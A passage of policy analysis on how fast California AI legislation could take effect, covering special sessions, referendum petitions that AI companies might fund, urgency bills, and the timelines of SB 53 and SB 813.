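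AVERI prefers a special session, which avoids the 31-day wait. Newsom called one in November 2024 to fund lawsuits against the incoming Trump administration, and he signed the resulting bills three months later. At that pace, an AI bill would arrive after he leaves office on 4 January. Becerra could also call a session. If it ended in late February, an ordinary bill passed in it would take effect in late May, seven months sooner than through the regular session.

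Opponents can also delay a law after the governor signs it by petitioning for a referendum. They have 90 days to collect signatures equal to 5 percent of the votes in the last election for governor. A successful petition suspends most laws until voters decide. Restaurant companies did this with a 2022 law on fast-food wages, then negotiated a replacement with unions and legislators the next year. AI companies could easily afford the same campaign, and a successful petition against a law signed in October 2027 would probably suspend it until the November 2028 election. Urgency bills are exempt from referendums, which gives legislators another reason to seek the two-thirds vote those bills require.

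Recent bills suggest a wide range of possible dates. SB 53 became law less than nine months after its introduction in January 2025, but only after legislators weakened it. SB 813, introduced the following month, took until September 2026. The December bills can carry over into a second year, and if the governor signed them in the fall of 2028, they would normally take effect on 1 January 2029.
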